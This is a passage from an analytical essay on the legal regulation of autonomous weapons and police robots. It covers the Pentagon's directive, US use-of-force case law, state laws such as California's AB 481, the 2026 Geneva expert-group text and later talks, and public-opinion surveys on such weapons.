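The exemption for defending a base covers only "materiel" targets, meaning things and not people. It can apply to a gun that shoots down rockets over a base, but not to a robot guard that selects intruders as targets by itself, even with a human guard watching. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons requires that the weapon have no autonomous mode, so the Pentagon could not avoid the review by buying a gun with such a mode and promising to leave it switched off.

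A second computer cannot stand in for the operator either. Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any judgement it reserves for the operator. But a guard could easily satisfy that rule on paper by approving every proposal on the screen.

Congress has so far mainly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved or fielded. Neither provision forbids any weapon. If the Pentagon finished the update that President Trump ordered in June 2026, the defence committees should have been told, even though the public has not.

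### What American police may do

American courts judge police use of force by whether it was reasonable. This test comes from the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and shooting someone counts as a seizure. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court considered an officer who had shot an unarmed 15-year-old fleeing a burglary. It held that police may not kill a fleeing suspect unless they have good reason to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Court told judges to assess force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene and to allow for the fact that officers make split-second decisions.

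The "reasonable" standard for police is less strict than the "strictly unavoidable" standard. A court may find a shooting reasonable even if, in hindsight, the officer could have waited. California has narrowed the gap since 2020 by allowing officers to kill only when necessary to defend human life.

The allowance courts make for officers' split-second decisions fits robots badly. A pilot hundreds of miles away can't claim that he fired because he feared for his own life, though he may have only a second to save a pupil's life, and a court would presumably take that into account. If the robot fires by itself, a judge can't take the view of an officer on the scene and would have to look at the people who sent the robot in or chose its settings. The Supreme Court made that easier in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) by unanimously rejecting a rule that considered only the moment of threat before a shooting.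 No American court appears to have ruled on a killing by a police robot, so much of this is guesswork.

Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, proposes that the more autonomous a police robot is, the less lethal its weapons should be. A remote-controlled or semi-autonomous robot with a human partner could use deadly force in the same situations as an officer. An autonomous robot with a human partner could carry less harmful weapons, but none designed only to kill. Sinclair would also make the authorities pay for lethal errors by autonomous machines, whether or not anyone was careless. Without such a rule, the parents of a pupil shot by mistake might lose their case because the programmer, the principal and the police chief had each acted reasonably. But compensation might not make the police more careful if an insurer or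 the taxpayer paid it.

Legislators have left most of these questions open. In *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari called American regulation of police robots "anemic". Their examples show that a law would have to cover a wide range of uses. In 2016, the year of the Dallas killing, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded man, and a ban on armed robots should not accidentally prevent that.

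California's AB 481, passed in 2021, covers unmanned ground vehicles, drones and other military-style equipment. A police force has to publish a policy for using the equipment, and elected politicians have to approve it at a public meeting. They may do so only if they find that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe. The force then reports every year on how it used the equipment, and the politicians decide whether to renew their approval. This law made San Francisco's proposal public. Isaacs and colleagues mention that police in Oakland also sought permission for robots that could use force, but withdrew the request in the same year. AB 481 does not limit what the politicians may approve, so a city council could still vote to allow a robot armed with a rifle.

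North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but legislators had narrowed the bill so that it did not cover Tasers and pepper spray. Federal law forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, but it does not cover ground robots. A 2023 Massachusetts bill, backed by the robot maker Boston Dynamics, would have banned weapons on robots more generally, with exceptions for the military and for bomb disposal.

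### The September text

International negotiators have concentrated on war. They meet in Geneva under a convention whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The convention's expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report dated 7 July 2026 and a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the group adopted its text.

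A week later, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's text confirms that the law of war applies to these weapons. It requires human judgement and control, sets out measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and deals with responsibility. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. Indirect control could be interpreted loosely enough to allow a sentry gun whose owner may have set its rule months before.

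In the last session before the adoption, the chair also said, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. The definition still covers a weapon that is given only a class of targets and works out which objects belong to it. On this reading, a missile sent after a known flotilla seems to fall outside the definition, while one programmed to find any enemy warship falls inside it, as does a gun that fires at any person in a zone. This distinction is close to the Pentagon's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

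Several governments regretted what the experts had left out. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Panama wanted practical guidance on how people should exercise control, and France wanted more work on reviewing weapons modified after approval. The ICRC had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people and a rule limiting the rest to striking objects that are military by nature. The experts seem to have included neither, since the ICRC was still asking for the ban in November.

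Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations and did not require constant human control. If enough governments read it that way, it will serve mainly as a starting point for later negotiations.

### Two more years of talks

The convention's members met again in November to decide what to do with the text. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a treaty, but the conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to that. The members instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

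The Brazilian ambassador told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WFTV, that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Austria had argued in September that states needed a common rule because each would otherwise interpret the law differently, and that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Panama doubted that the same talks were worth repeating for a second decade.

Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions. Its delegate said in September that existing law applies to these weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. In November, Russia held up the first day of the meeting by objecting to the agenda.

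The United States has taken a more constructive tone. It praised the September text but said the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It wanted several years of work, with technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In November, according to the radio station KIOS, it proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Reuters reports that both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and campaigners accuse them of protecting their own weapons programmes.

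The two governments are right that existing law applies, and the American questions are real. An officer who has to take feasible precautions needs to know what that means when he can't tell which target his weapon will select. But it is hard to see why optional guidelines would answer this question sooner than a treaty would, and if each state judges its own controls, the states that most need checking will be judging themselves.

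The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told KIOS that better technology can't fix the ethical problem of an algorithm deciding who dies. The ICRC also fears that such weapons will reach armed groups and criminals, and Anews reports that the UN human rights office shares this concern. After the November meeting, the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity.

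Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate a treaty based on the experts' text. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to Anews. Supporters could leave the Geneva talks and write a treaty without the objectors, as states did in 1997 after the same convention had failed to ban anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and in 2025 and 2026 five European countries that border Russia left it because they feared an attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have the same problem, because the states most likely to use the weapons would have the strongest reasons to stay out.

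Even a strict treaty under the Geneva convention might do little to restrict police robots, because the convention deals with weapons in armed conflict. The ICRC's proposed ban would help indirectly, since it covers developing anti-personnel weapons as well as using them, and police forces often buy what armies have paid to develop.

### Surveys and the public conscience

Campaigners also appeal to public opinion. Under the Martens clause, which dates from 1899, the principles of humanity and the public conscience still protect people in war where no treaty covers a case. Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that the clause counts against these weapons if most people find them repugnant. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon illegal.

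The campaigners' best-known evidence is a survey of nearly 19,000 adults in 28 countries that Ipsos conducted for them in December 2020. About six in ten opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and about two in ten supported it. Two thirds of the opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill.

Respondents read in the question that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of the weapons, which may have suggested that something was wrong with the weapons. The question then described systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. The Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles, fits that description, but few respondents can have been thinking of such a gun. Ipsos interviewed people online, so the sample over-represented educated city dwellers in poorer countries.

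A 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, commissioned by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, found similar opposition. Asked about the trend towards "completely autonomous robotic weapons in war", 55% were against it and 26% in favour. Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the Pentagon's directive, suspected that people were answering without context. In two experiments published in 2016, he gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different information before asking their views. People were significantly more willing to develop the weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if that would protect American troops.

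Those results don't make the opposition insincere. Most people dislike many things in general that they would accept to save somebody they care about, and Horowitz's scenarios stressed the benefits much as the Ipsos wording stressed the doubts. Somebody could run the opposite experiment by telling people about the school in Minab first. The surveys also predate the heavy news coverage of small attack drones in Ukraine, and opinion could have moved either way since then.

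None of the surveys asked about police. San Francisco's supervisors reversed their vote on lethal robots after a week of protests, but the protests don't show what most residents thought. A useful survey would specify where the robot is, what weapon it carries and who decides to fire. Many parents might accept a remote pilot with pepper gel in their child's school but refuse a machine that shoots by itself, and a general question about "police robots" would not separate those two views.
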